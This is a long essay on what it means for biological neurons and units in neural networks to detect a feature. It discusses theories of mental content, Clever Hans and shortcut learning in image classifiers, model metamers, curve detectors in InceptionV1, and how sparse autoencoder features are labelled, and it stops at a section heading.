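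Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, gives the example of a natural scene on a computer screen, which strongly activates V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Nobody could tell from this alone whether V1 detects images on screens, whole scenes or simple edges. Researchers therefore vary these properties separately, as Ewert did with length and direction of movement. This can rule out a candidate feature that sometimes occurs without the response, but not one defined as a list of everything that caused the response.

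### Objects or patterns of light

The distality problem is about how far out in the world the detected feature lies. Light reflected from a fly forms an image on the retina, which leads to activity in the optic nerve. The snap correlates with all of these, and generally best with the ones nearest to it. If an experimenter projected the right moving image onto the retina, the frog would presumably snap even with no fly there. So the formula tends to identify the retinal image, rather than the fly, as the detected feature, which seems wrong because the frog needs to eat.

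The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* gives a reason for preferring objects. An animal has to combine what it sees with memory and its other senses, and for that it needs information about the things the light came from, not about the light striking its retina. This is persuasive for animals with flexible behaviour. But the essay also says that simple reflexes, such as blinking at a bright light, needn't represent anything, and a frog's snap might be closer to a blink than to a human judgement.

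The evidence from toads is mixed. Ewert varied the distance of the cardboard and found that toads respond to its actual size, from 5 to 10 mm, rather than its visual angle. In freely moving toads, tectal cells also responded to actual size, while retinal cells responded to visual angle. This is the kind of perceptual constancy that Burge requires, and it suggests that the response is about an object outside the toad.

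A toad snaps at the front end of a black strip moving across a white background, but at the back end of a white strip moving across a black background. It usually misses the white strip because it snaps behind it. Ewert explains that in both cases the toad aims at the place where the light dims as the strip passes. The toad therefore aims at a change in the light rather than at the prey's head.

Size constancy does not fully solve the problem either. A toad can judge distance only from cues that reach its senses, so a long list of combinations of image size and distance cue would match its response as well as "object between 5 and 10 mm" does. Anyone who claims that the response represents the object has to explain why it doesn't represent the list instead.

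### Four theories of content

Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Ruth Garrett Millikan and Karen Neander have each proposed adding something to the mapping from stimuli to responses so that some causes of a response count as errors.

Dretske's 1981 theory needed an account of error, because a signal that makes F certain can't be false. He therefore distinguished a learning period, in which a teacher corrects the learner until the response occurs only when F is present. The response gets its content from that period, and if anything else causes it later, the response is an error. Fodor objected that the learning period doesn't make F the content. If a child learns "horse" in daylight but would have said it of a cow at night, then even during the lessons her response carried only the information that either a horse or a cow seen at night was present. The theory also doesn't fit the toad, which according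 to Ewert distinguishes prey from other objects as soon as it has changed from a tadpole, with no experience of catching anything. Dretske later relied on functions instead, arguing that a state acquires the function of indicating F when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates F.

Fodor's own proposal, asymmetric dependence, uses neither history nor function. Cows at night cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped causing these thoughts, cows at night would stop too, but horses would still cause them if cows at night did not. The thoughts are therefore about horses. Applied to the frog, the same test has the less welcome result that snapping at a pellet is not a mistake. If flies evolved to be white and no longer caused snaps, dark pellets still would. If small dark moving things stopped causing snaps, flies would stop too. The response to flies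 depends on the response to small dark moving things, so the snap represents those things, which include pellets.

The test can also be applied to causes inside the animal, since flies cause snaps only because certain retinal images do. Fodor answered that no single kind of image mediates the response to a distant object, and that an open-ended list of images isn't suitable as the cause in a law. This answer is more convincing for people, who can recognise a horse from its sound or hoofprints, than for a toad, which has a small, fixed set of visual cues.

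Millikan and Neander appeal to biological functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such theories usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it, so a function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. A state with the function of representing flies can fail in the same way.

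Millikan looks at the systems that use a signal, which she calls its consumers. On her account, the signal represents the condition that had to hold for these systems to work in the way that led selection to preserve them. In frogs, the consumers control the tongue and digestion. They helped ancestral frogs survive only when the thing caught was nourishing, so the signal represents frog food. Snapping at a pellet is therefore an error. The signal doesn't represent the retinal image, because the image doesn't nourish the frog. Critics reply that this gives the signal a content to which the visual system isn't sensitive. The frog's eye responds in the same way to a fly and to a pellet of the right size, and its convexity detectors soon stop responding to a motionless fly after the light flickers.

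In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander proposes that a state represents C if it has the function of being produced in response to C. The toad's tectal cells were selected to respond to a certain shape and movement. The prey's nutritional value explains why firing was useful, but it doesn't cause the cells to fire. On her account, the cells therefore represent something small and elongated that moves lengthwise, and their response to a strip of cardboard moving this way is correct. Error is still possible, because after Ewert's operation the cells fired at upright bars, which they don't have the function of responding to. Neander argues that the cells represent the moving object rather than its retinal image because the toad responds to the image as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

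| Theory | What it adds to the mapping | What a toad's hunting response represents | Is hunting cardboard an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mapping | nothing | everything that causes it | no |
| Dretske (1981) | a learning period | unclear, since the response is innate | unclear |
| Fodor | dependence of some causal links on others | a small thing moving lengthwise | no |
| Millikan | history and function of the consumers | toad food | yes |
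| Neander | history and function of the response | a small thing moving lengthwise | no |

The two theories that rely most on evolution differ about the cardboard. According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. In the toad's past, wormlike things were mostly food, so selection for catching one was also selection for catching the other. Neander's answer depends largely on the phrase "in response to". If she required only that the cells covary with C, they would represent both the shape and the food. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, points out that Neander limits her theory to simple cognition without concepts. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan goes further, saying that neither informational nor teleological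 theories can pick out the fine-grained contents that people normally attribute to mental states.

The toad's response may not have content that specific. If nothing in the toad's brain or behaviour distinguishes food from small things moving lengthwise, there may be no further fact about which one the response represents. A weaker conclusion is still possible, because some causes of the response can count as errors under every theory in the table except the bare mapping.

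### A horse, or a cow at night

Suppose that a unit in an image classifier fires for 950 of 1,000 pictures of horses, 18 of 20 pictures of cows at night, and 10 of 980 other pictures. It could be a horse detector that makes mistakes, or a reliable detector of horses and of cows at night.

| Candidate feature | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 95.0% | 2.8% | 0.922 |
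| Horse or cow at night | 94.9% | 1.0% | 0.939 |

The unit meets the stable-response criterion for both features, and it fits the stranger one slightly better. A researcher who calls it a horse detector is relying on more than these numbers, most likely on knowing that the network's makers wanted it to recognise horses.

Training might turn that fact about the makers into a fact about the network. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia allows functions to arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process", and training is an obvious candidate. Poldrack explains that a network has an objective function, a formal measure of how well it performs its task, and a learning rule that changes its connections to improve that measure. If a connection is strong because it helped the network label horses correctly, then labelling horses explains why the connection is there, much as pumping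 blood explains why the heart is there.

How much this settles depends on the training pictures. If they included cows at night labelled "cow", the learning rule worked against the unit whenever it helped produce the answer "horse" for one of them, so any remaining tendency to do so is a failure by the standard of the training. If someone had wrongly labelled those pictures "horse", training would have encouraged the response, and firing at a cow at night would be part of what the unit was trained to do. If the training set had no cows at night, training neither encouraged nor discouraged the response. The training history then does not settle the disputed case, and the difficulty that Fodor raised for Dretske's learning period returns.

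Another complication is that the objective measures the whole network's output, while the question is about one unit. A network could label every picture correctly with units that each respond to an odd mixture of things, if later layers combine them so that the unwanted responses cancel out. In that network, firing for a cow at night wouldn't be a malfunction, because the rest of the network would have developed to compensate for it. The unit may well have a function, but a good score on the label "horse" isn't enough to show that its function is to respond to horses.

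Training supplies a standard of error, but it also leaves the distality problem in place. A frog's survival depends on catching real flies, whereas a classifier is trained to match labels that people gave to photographs. If the later layers are the unit's consumers, they succeeded in training by matching those labels, so Millikan's theory might imply that the unit represents "picture that people would label as a horse" rather than "horse". That would include a photograph of a convincing statue.

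If functions come from training, nobody can tell what a unit represents from the weights alone, without also knowing about the training data and the objective. A thought experiment by Donald Davidson helps to show this. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a man. The blog post *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses the common intuition that the copy would have thoughts. According to theories such as Millikan's and Neander's, it would have none, because it has no evolutionary past. By the same reasoning, a network whose weights came from a random number generator would detect nothing, even if its weights were identical to those of a trained classifier. This will never happen in practice, and a copied file of weights has the history of the original.

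### Error as a false prediction

One way to define error without appealing to a system's history is to look at what its state leads it to expect. Someone who takes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when she shines a torch on it, and perhaps expects it to neigh. The torch shows a cow, so her expectation was false. If she had expected a horse or a cow with equal confidence, she would have made no mistake, and "horse or cow at night" would be a fair description of her state. On this view, the error lies in the false predictions the state causes, however the state arose, so the swamp copy can make mistakes too.

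Researchers can test the proposal. Suppose a video model, trained to predict the next frames of a film, has a unit that fires for an animal in the dark. If a light comes on, the model may predict a horse's head where the next frame shows horns. The researchers could then reduce the unit's activation and see whether the false prediction goes away. If it does, they have evidence that the unit contributed to a mistake about that animal and was not just responding to a mixed category.

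The proposal helps less with the toad. When Ewert removed the prey just as the toad had fixed its eyes on it, the toad still snapped, gulped and wiped its mouth. Once the sequence has started, it runs to the end whether or not there is anything to swallow, so there is little reason to think that the toad predicted food. A plain image classifier is similar, since it produces a label and stops. If the label is treated as a prediction of what a person would say, the possible error is again about labels.

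There is also a risk of circularity. To say that a state led to a false prediction of a horse's head, a researcher must know that the prediction was about a horse's head, which raises the disjunction problem for the prediction. A video model can avoid this because it predicts pixel values for the next frame, and a program can compare them with the actual values without interpreting them. But the error found this way is about the model's next input, which is proximal, so the distality problem remains. To describe the mistake as one about the animal, a researcher would have to show that the same unit leads to matching errors across many views, lighting conditions and kinds of input that have little in common except the animal they show.

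## Image classifiers that respond to the wrong cue

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him for sums, dates and musical notes. An official commission found no trickery in 1904. If F is "the answer is seven" and R is seven taps, Hans met the stable-response criterion at his usual performances. *Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that revealed what the horse was responding to.

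Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody did. In another test, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 once the two men knew the totals. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't.

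The cue was the questioner's posture. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without meaning to, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but didn't move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. In an ordinary performance, the questioner's head moved at the right number, so only an experiment that separated the two could show which one Hans was responding to. Hans was very good at detecting these movements. He responded to ones that most observers never noticed, from as far as three and a half metres away.

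Such experiments can mislead if the intervention is incomplete. Von Osten at first insisted on smaller blinders, which often left it unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. Von Osten counted the unclear trials as trials without sight, and by that count Hans was right about 53% of the time and seemed not to need visual signals.

### A tag in the corner of the picture

Machine learning researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answers from the wrong cue. Such a cue, also called a shortcut, goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. The best-known example involves pictures of horses. It comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One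 was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and applies a simple rule to the summary. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a score for ranking pictures with horses above pictures without) of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the calculation from the classifier's score for "horse", dividing that score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the total. The result is a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse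 pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

A heatmap only suggests what a classifier relies on, so the researchers edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier answered "horse". The famous horse classifier that depended on a tag was therefore the Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network.

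The network used bands of plain blue at the edges of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. It needed square pictures, so the software padded pictures of other shapes by repeating their border pixels, which usually produced these bands in pictures of aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

The Fisher vector classifier responded to more than the tag, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The researchers grouped its heatmaps by similarity and found that some centred on a horse and rider, some on the tag, and others on wooden hurdles and similar objects from riding events. Its responses best fitted a feature something like "horse with rider, or tag, or hurdle", the kind of disjunction that is a problem for philosophical theories of content.

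### The same fault in foundation models

Many image classifiers today are built on foundation models, large networks that a developer trains on broad data and that other people adapt to particular tasks. These classifiers can still respond to the wrong cue. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that CLIP, a foundation model trained to match pictures to their captions, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the lower left corner. They built a classifier on CLIP to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they put a logo on every picture. Two other foundation models relied on the truck itself.

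In a more serious example from the same work, the researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of a medical version of CLIP, using chest X-rays from two collections. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, with the two classes weighted equally. It made no mistakes on the older collection, which contained no COVID-19 cases, but wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without the disease in the newer one. The medical CLIP model had represented X-rays as similar because of written annotations on them, and the classifier inherited this. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a simpler test by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers did just as well as before.

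Training produces such faults because it reinforces reliance on any cue that reduces errors. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), which examines traces of the camera in large general-purpose image collections, networks even rely on a simple cue over a more informative one that is harder to learn. For *ICON decomposition* (2026), researchers trained ten copies of an older network on medical images in which a mark left by the microscope correlated with one diagnosis to varying degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more the network relied on the mark.

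Models that answer questions about pictures have similar weaknesses. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated pictures containing a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about them. OpenAI's o3 was right 50.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% on ordinary benchmark questions, while guessing would be right 40.7% of the time. But the researchers started with questions that another model, GPT-4o, got wrong, and kept only those on which the cue lowered some model's accuracy by at least 30 points. The results therefore show how badly a well-chosen cue can mislead a model, but they don't measure how often this happens. Newer models have replaced all 15 and may do better.

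### Separating the horse from the tag

An invented example shows why an ordinary test misses a shortcut. Suppose that 90% of horse photographs and 5% of other photographs carry a tag, and that a detector outputs "horse" whenever it finds a tag. In a balanced test drawn from these photographs, the detector correctly classifies 90% of the horses and 95% of the others, so it scores 92.5%. Its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate is 0.85, which meets the stable-response criterion for almost any threshold.

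If a researcher edits the pictures so that half of the horse pictures and half of the others have a tag, the detector classifies 500 pictures in each group correctly and scores 50%, the same as guessing. The difference between its hit rate and false-alarm rate is 0. Both results are the same for any share of tagged pictures, as long as the share is equal in both groups.

A crossed design varies two properties independently. The table compares four possible detectors. Its middle columns give the share of each group that each detector labels "horse".

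| What the detector responds to | Tagged horses | Untagged horses | Tagged others | Untagged others | Ordinary score | Crossed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Horse, with random mistakes | 92.5% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Horse or tag | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 75% |
| Horse and tag together | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 75% |

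The ordinary test can't distinguish the tag detector from a horse detector that makes occasional mistakes, and both score lower on it than two detectors that depend partly on the tag. Only 150 of its 2,000 pictures have a horse without a tag or a tag without a horse. A stable mapping on one distribution of pictures therefore doesn't show which feature a detector responds to. The crossed test narrows the possibilities, but the last two detectors both get 75% overall, so a researcher has to look at the four groups separately to tell them apart.

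Crossed tests are now common in research on shortcuts. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tries methods for removing a watermark from training pictures, then tests the retrained classifier on pictures where the watermark appears equally often in every class. The removal relies on a supplied map of the watermark's location. Both steps require prior knowledge of the watermark, which nobody had for PASCAL VOC.

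### Comparing mistakes

It also helps to compare a network's mistakes with people's. Wichmann and Geirhos recommend a measure called error consistency, which asks whether two observers get the same pictures wrong more often than their accuracies would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 92.5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 86.1% of pictures by chance, and κ is 0. If they get exactly the same pictures wrong, κ is 1. On the ordinary test, the tag detector and the horse detector that makes random mistakes should have a κ close to 0 despite their identical scores.

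Researchers can make this comparison without a theory about which cue causes the errors. A value near 0 is good evidence that a network and a person work differently. A high value is weaker evidence that they work alike, because both may fail on a picture just because it is blurred. Wichmann and Geirhos concluded in 2023 that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

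### Pictures that people can't recognise

In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as a pure yellow light and the right mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their method reveals what a network ignores without anyone having to guess it beforehand.

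Feather and colleagues fed an ordinary picture to a network and recorded the activations at one stage. They then gradually adjusted the pixels of a random-noise picture, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the picture produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Each stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it, so the label is some function g(h(x)), where h(x) is the activations that picture x produces at the chosen stage. Two pictures with the same h must therefore get the same label. The researchers accepted the adjusted picture, called a metamer, only if its activations matched the original's far better than two random pictures' activations match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

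People then sorted the metamers and ordinary pictures into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Networks | How well people recognised metamers from late stages |
|---|---|
| Ten visual networks with standard training | close to guessing |
| Four visual networks trained without labels | close to guessing |
| Two visual networks trained to rely less on texture | no better than for standard networks |
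| Visual networks with adversarial training | better, but much worse than ordinary pictures |

In adversarial training, developers make tiny changes to a picture, designed to alter the network's label, and train the network to keep the right one. Feather and colleagues also tested two networks that recognise spoken words. People had to pick each word from 793 options, and they again did much worse on metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise. Two of the visual networks ranked first and second at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, although all the networks tested are now several years old.

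A network's invariances are the changes to an input that leave its response the same. A good horse detector needs some, because horses appear in many poses and kinds of light. The metamers show that these networks also had many invariances that people lack. A network could label photographs of horses almost perfectly and still respond the same way to a picture in which nobody can find a horse. If such pictures made up the contrast class, the network's false-alarm rate would be 100% by construction, so its hit rate could not be higher than its false-alarm rate.

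The experiment shows that the property the networks respond to is much broader than "picture of a horse". It doesn't show that they are unreliable on photographs, because the pictures it used practically never occur unless a researcher with access to the weights makes them. Other networks also failed on most of the metamers that people failed to recognise. If the noise contained a real sign of a horse that people miss, other networks that had learned from similar photographs would presumably respond to it. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own.

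### Requiring stability under every relevant change

A defender of the stable-response criterion can strengthen it so that it excludes tag detectors. Let z stand for the other properties of a picture, such as whether it has a tag, what is in the background and how bright it is. The stronger criterion requires that, for every relevant z,

P(R | F, z, C) − P(R | not-F, z, C) ≥ δ.

The researcher should set z by intervening, for instance by pasting in a tag, so that nothing else changes. The tag detector now scores 0 both with and without a tag. The detector for "horse or tag" scores 0 when there is a tag, and the detector for "horse and tag" scores 0 when there isn't. The horse detector with random mistakes scores 0.85 either way, so it is the only one of the four that passes.

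The stronger version improves on the original formula by supplying much of the missing requirement that a system respond *because of* the feature. It also explains why Pfungst's experiments were so convincing, and it allows for a system that uses a shortcut but still detects the feature. When every picture had a logo, the accuracy of the truck classifier built on CLIP fell by 4.5 percentage points to 80.5%, still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight kinds. The classifier seems to have detected kinds of truck with some help from logos, although the average may hide a larger drop for garbage trucks.

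But as with prompts, no finite set of tests can establish stability under every relevant change. Testing every combination of a horse's presence or absence with ten other properties that a picture either has or lacks takes 2,048 kinds of picture, and with twenty other properties it takes about two million. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because its results apply only to pictures drawn in the same way. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 random pictures, a researcher can be 95% confident that its error rate on such pictures is below about 0.1%, but the sample would almost certainly not include a metamer. The results also can't single out one feature, because for any finite test set, some other possible classifier gives the same answers on that set and different answers elsewhere.

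Evidence is mixed on whether a system that passes many kinds of test will pass the rest. Among 25 networks with adversarial training, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to adversarial changes and how recognisable the metamers were. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on pictures with misleading cues, and its accuracy on cues it had not met in training rose from 35% to 78%. They suggest that it learned a general skill, attending to the whole scene. But the most obvious answer was wrong in all these pictures, so the model may just have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would also help to explain why its overall performance fell by 14%.

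The word "relevant" is also a problem. If it covers every change to the pixels, metamers count, and probably no existing network detects anything. If it covers only changes that leave the horse alone, researchers have to decide which properties belong to the horse and which merely accompany it. A tag clearly doesn't belong to the horse, but a saddle is less clear, and without the animal's outline there would be no picture of a horse to detect. Researchers can't use the test to decide this, because they need the answer to design the test.

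Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making a more modest claim, such as that a classifier responds to horses rather than tags, or to horses rather than hurdles. A crossed test can establish a claim of this kind. Each such result rules out one alternative cue, and the strength of a claim that the classifier detects horses depends on which alternatives researchers have ruled out.

### Shortcuts and illusions in human vision

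People also use shortcuts. They expect boats on water, and they misjudge colours in unusual light. Feather and colleagues mention human metamers for colour, texture and objects crowded together at the edge of vision. If detecting a feature required stability under every possible change, people wouldn't detect colours or horses either. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the criterion, since a standard that nobody meets can't distinguish between systems. A looser criterion could still rule out the tag detector, which fails when someone crops the picture.

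Using a shortcut can also be sensible. In the invented example, if a picture has an even chance of showing a horse, finding a tag raises the probability to about 95%. A person looking at a very blurred picture would be right to take the tag into account. Relying on the tag becomes a problem when the response follows it even though the picture clearly shows whether a horse is there.

A person can also discount a cue after learning that it is misleading. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by telling GPT-4o that a picture might contain misleading features and asking it to describe them before answering. Its accuracy on pictures with misleading cues rose from 43% to 58%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points. It still did much worse on the misleading pictures than on ordinary questions, where it scored 79%.

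Human metamers also seem less damaging than those of the networks. Someone who can't distinguish two yellows can still recognise a horse painted in either of them, whereas the networks' metamers kept the label "horse" but lost everything that people would recognise as a horse. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Feather and colleagues could search for a network's metamers by reading its activations and calculating how each pixel affected them. Nobody can do this for the late stages of a person's visual system. *MAME* describes a later method that uses feedback from human observers instead, but people may still have strange invariances that no experiment has found.

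## Neurons and learned features called detectors

Researchers also use the word "detector" for single units inside a network. The best-documented examples are the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of units in an early layer of the network that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves facing a particular way. The units developed as InceptionV1 learned to label photographs, although nobody trained them to respond to curves. To apply the stable-response criterion to one of these units, we can take F to be "a curve facing this way" and R to be "an activation above some chosen value".

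### Seven lines of evidence

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units really detect curves.

| Line of evidence | What the researchers did | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | adjusted the pixels of a picture to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and got curves | response to inputs |
| Dataset examples | collected the photographs that activated the unit most, and found curves facing the expected way | response to inputs |
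| Synthetic examples | drew curves with various directions, curvatures and backgrounds | response to inputs |
| Joint tuning | rotated a picture until one unit stopped responding and its neighbour in the family started | response to inputs |
| Implementation | read the weights leading into the unit | how the unit is built |
| Use | read the weights leading out of it | how later units use it |
| Handwritten circuit | set the weights of an artificial copy by hand | how the unit is built |

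To get the top four results, the researchers chose or changed the input and recorded the activation, much as Lettvin and Ewert did with frogs and toads. Feature visualisation is stronger evidence than a collection of photographs because everything in the final picture is there only because it raised the activation. This supplies some of the "because of" that the formula leaves out. But all four results would be the same if the unit had no connections to any later unit, so they don't show that its activation affects the rest of the network.

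The other three arguments concern circuits, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them. The curve units get most of their input from line units and simpler curve units in earlier layers. The strong positive weights between a simple curve unit and a later one for the same direction are arranged along a curve. The curve units send their output mainly to units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Weights are useful evidence because they determine the response to every possible input, while a test with pictures covers only the pictures used. However, Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

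In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve units by hand, and these units' responses to drawn curves approximate those of the originals across a range of radii and directions. This shows that the method they found in the original weights is enough to produce the responses to curves. It can't show that the original units respond to nothing else, since the copies may lack whatever causes an unwanted response. Olah and colleagues accept that their arguments don't rule out a second kind of stimulus, and claim only that any such stimulus is rare or has a weaker effect.

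### One curve unit on ordinary photographs

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied one unit, 3b:379, in more detail in *Curve Detectors*. It is active in about 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always contained the right kind of curve. But strong activation is very rare, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the unit was weakly active or silent on most of the images labelled as curves. If R is strong activation, the measured hit rate on ordinary photographs is therefore below one half, and the unit fails the criterion when δ is 0.5.

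Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors, and they could be right. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million image patches contain a clear curve and that the unit is strongly active for exactly those. If the labeller wrongly labels 1% of the other 999,000 as curves, he adds 9,990 false curves to the 1,000 real ones. The measured hit rate is then about 9%, although the true rate is 100%.

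This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the unit's response being correct where it differs from the person's label. The researchers make a similar assumption about images in which Cammarata had found no curve but the unit was active. They displayed which earlier units had contributed to the activity, found faint curves in many of the images, and suggested that the unit was "a superhuman curve detector" in these cases. Since those earlier units mostly respond to lines and curves, the display may tend to show curves even where there is little to see. Having several people label the images independently would be a better check.

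The researchers also estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation, a measure that gives more weight to rare but strong responses. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The researchers think the other 45% comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that wrongly activate the unit.

Drawings avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows what is in them. They also help test for shortcuts. A simple drawn curve could raise the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above the average, which is evidence that it was not just a clock detector, even though many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks. Drawn angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The unit's preference for curves over corners and straight lines is well established, but its response to a particular curve is less stable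 than the name "curve detector" suggests, because barely perceptible changes to a curve sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

The name given to a unit can depend heavily on the researcher's judgement. One unit in the next layer seemed to respond to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues think "tilted 3D circle" is a better description.

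### Units with several meanings, and learned features

Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. It may meet the stable-response criterion for "cat face, car front or cat leg", the kind of disjunction that was a problem in the frog case. Olah and colleagues argue that the three share no subtle property, because feature visualisation produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

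One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) illustrates this with two features that share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. h is 1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and a simple nonlinear rule recovers about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear rule recovers only half, so a researcher who used a linear probe might wrongly conclude that the network had largely lost both features.

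Units can also be polysemantic without crowding. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to two units, both units respond to both features, yet no information is lost. In that case, the researcher is examining individual units instead of the directions that represent the features.

Sparse autoencoders are a way of searching for better parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Each entry in the list is a learned feature with its own direction, so the autoencoder approximates the activations h as

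h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where aᵢ says how active learned feature i is and dᵢ is its direction. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sizes of the aᵢ. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this method found curve detectors that were missing from the known family of units.

An autoencoder doesn't supply names for its learned features, and there are too many for people to name by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model examples of text on which a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. The language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the correlation between predicted and actual activation is the interpretability score. This is almost an automated version of the stable-response criterion, with the description as F and the activation as R.

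### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested such descriptions on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. They used public autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with over 30,000 learned features. One feature in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", worked well. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences ordered from least to most related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, a procedure called steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

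Another learned feature, in layer 29, was described as "references to coffee" but was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a coffin, while the modified one used words like "casket" instead. Suppressing the feature removed the word but not the idea, which supports their view that the feature represents the letters "coff" rather than coffee. Similarly, a feature described as concerning Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals".

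An automatic description could miss this. Suppose that a collection of text contains 97 mentions of coffee for every 3 of coffins, and that a learned feature is active on all of them and nothing else. The description "coffee" is then right for 97% of the feature's activations. The false-alarm rate is tiny if the contrast class is all other words in the collection, but 100% if it is other words beginning with "coff".

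The descriptions were also poor at telling learned features apart. Ronge and colleagues took five features from layer 18 that were all related to coffee and chose ten words or phrases to suit each description. The matching feature responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on nearly 97% of all tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Since few tokens relate to the climate, its false-alarm rate must also be close to 97%, and its hit rate can exceed that by only about three percentage points. A higher threshold for R might give a better result. The researchers say that their examples aren't representative, so we can't tell from them how common such mistakes are, but they do show that a plausible description isn't enough to establish what a feature detects.

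### The same neuron in different collections of text

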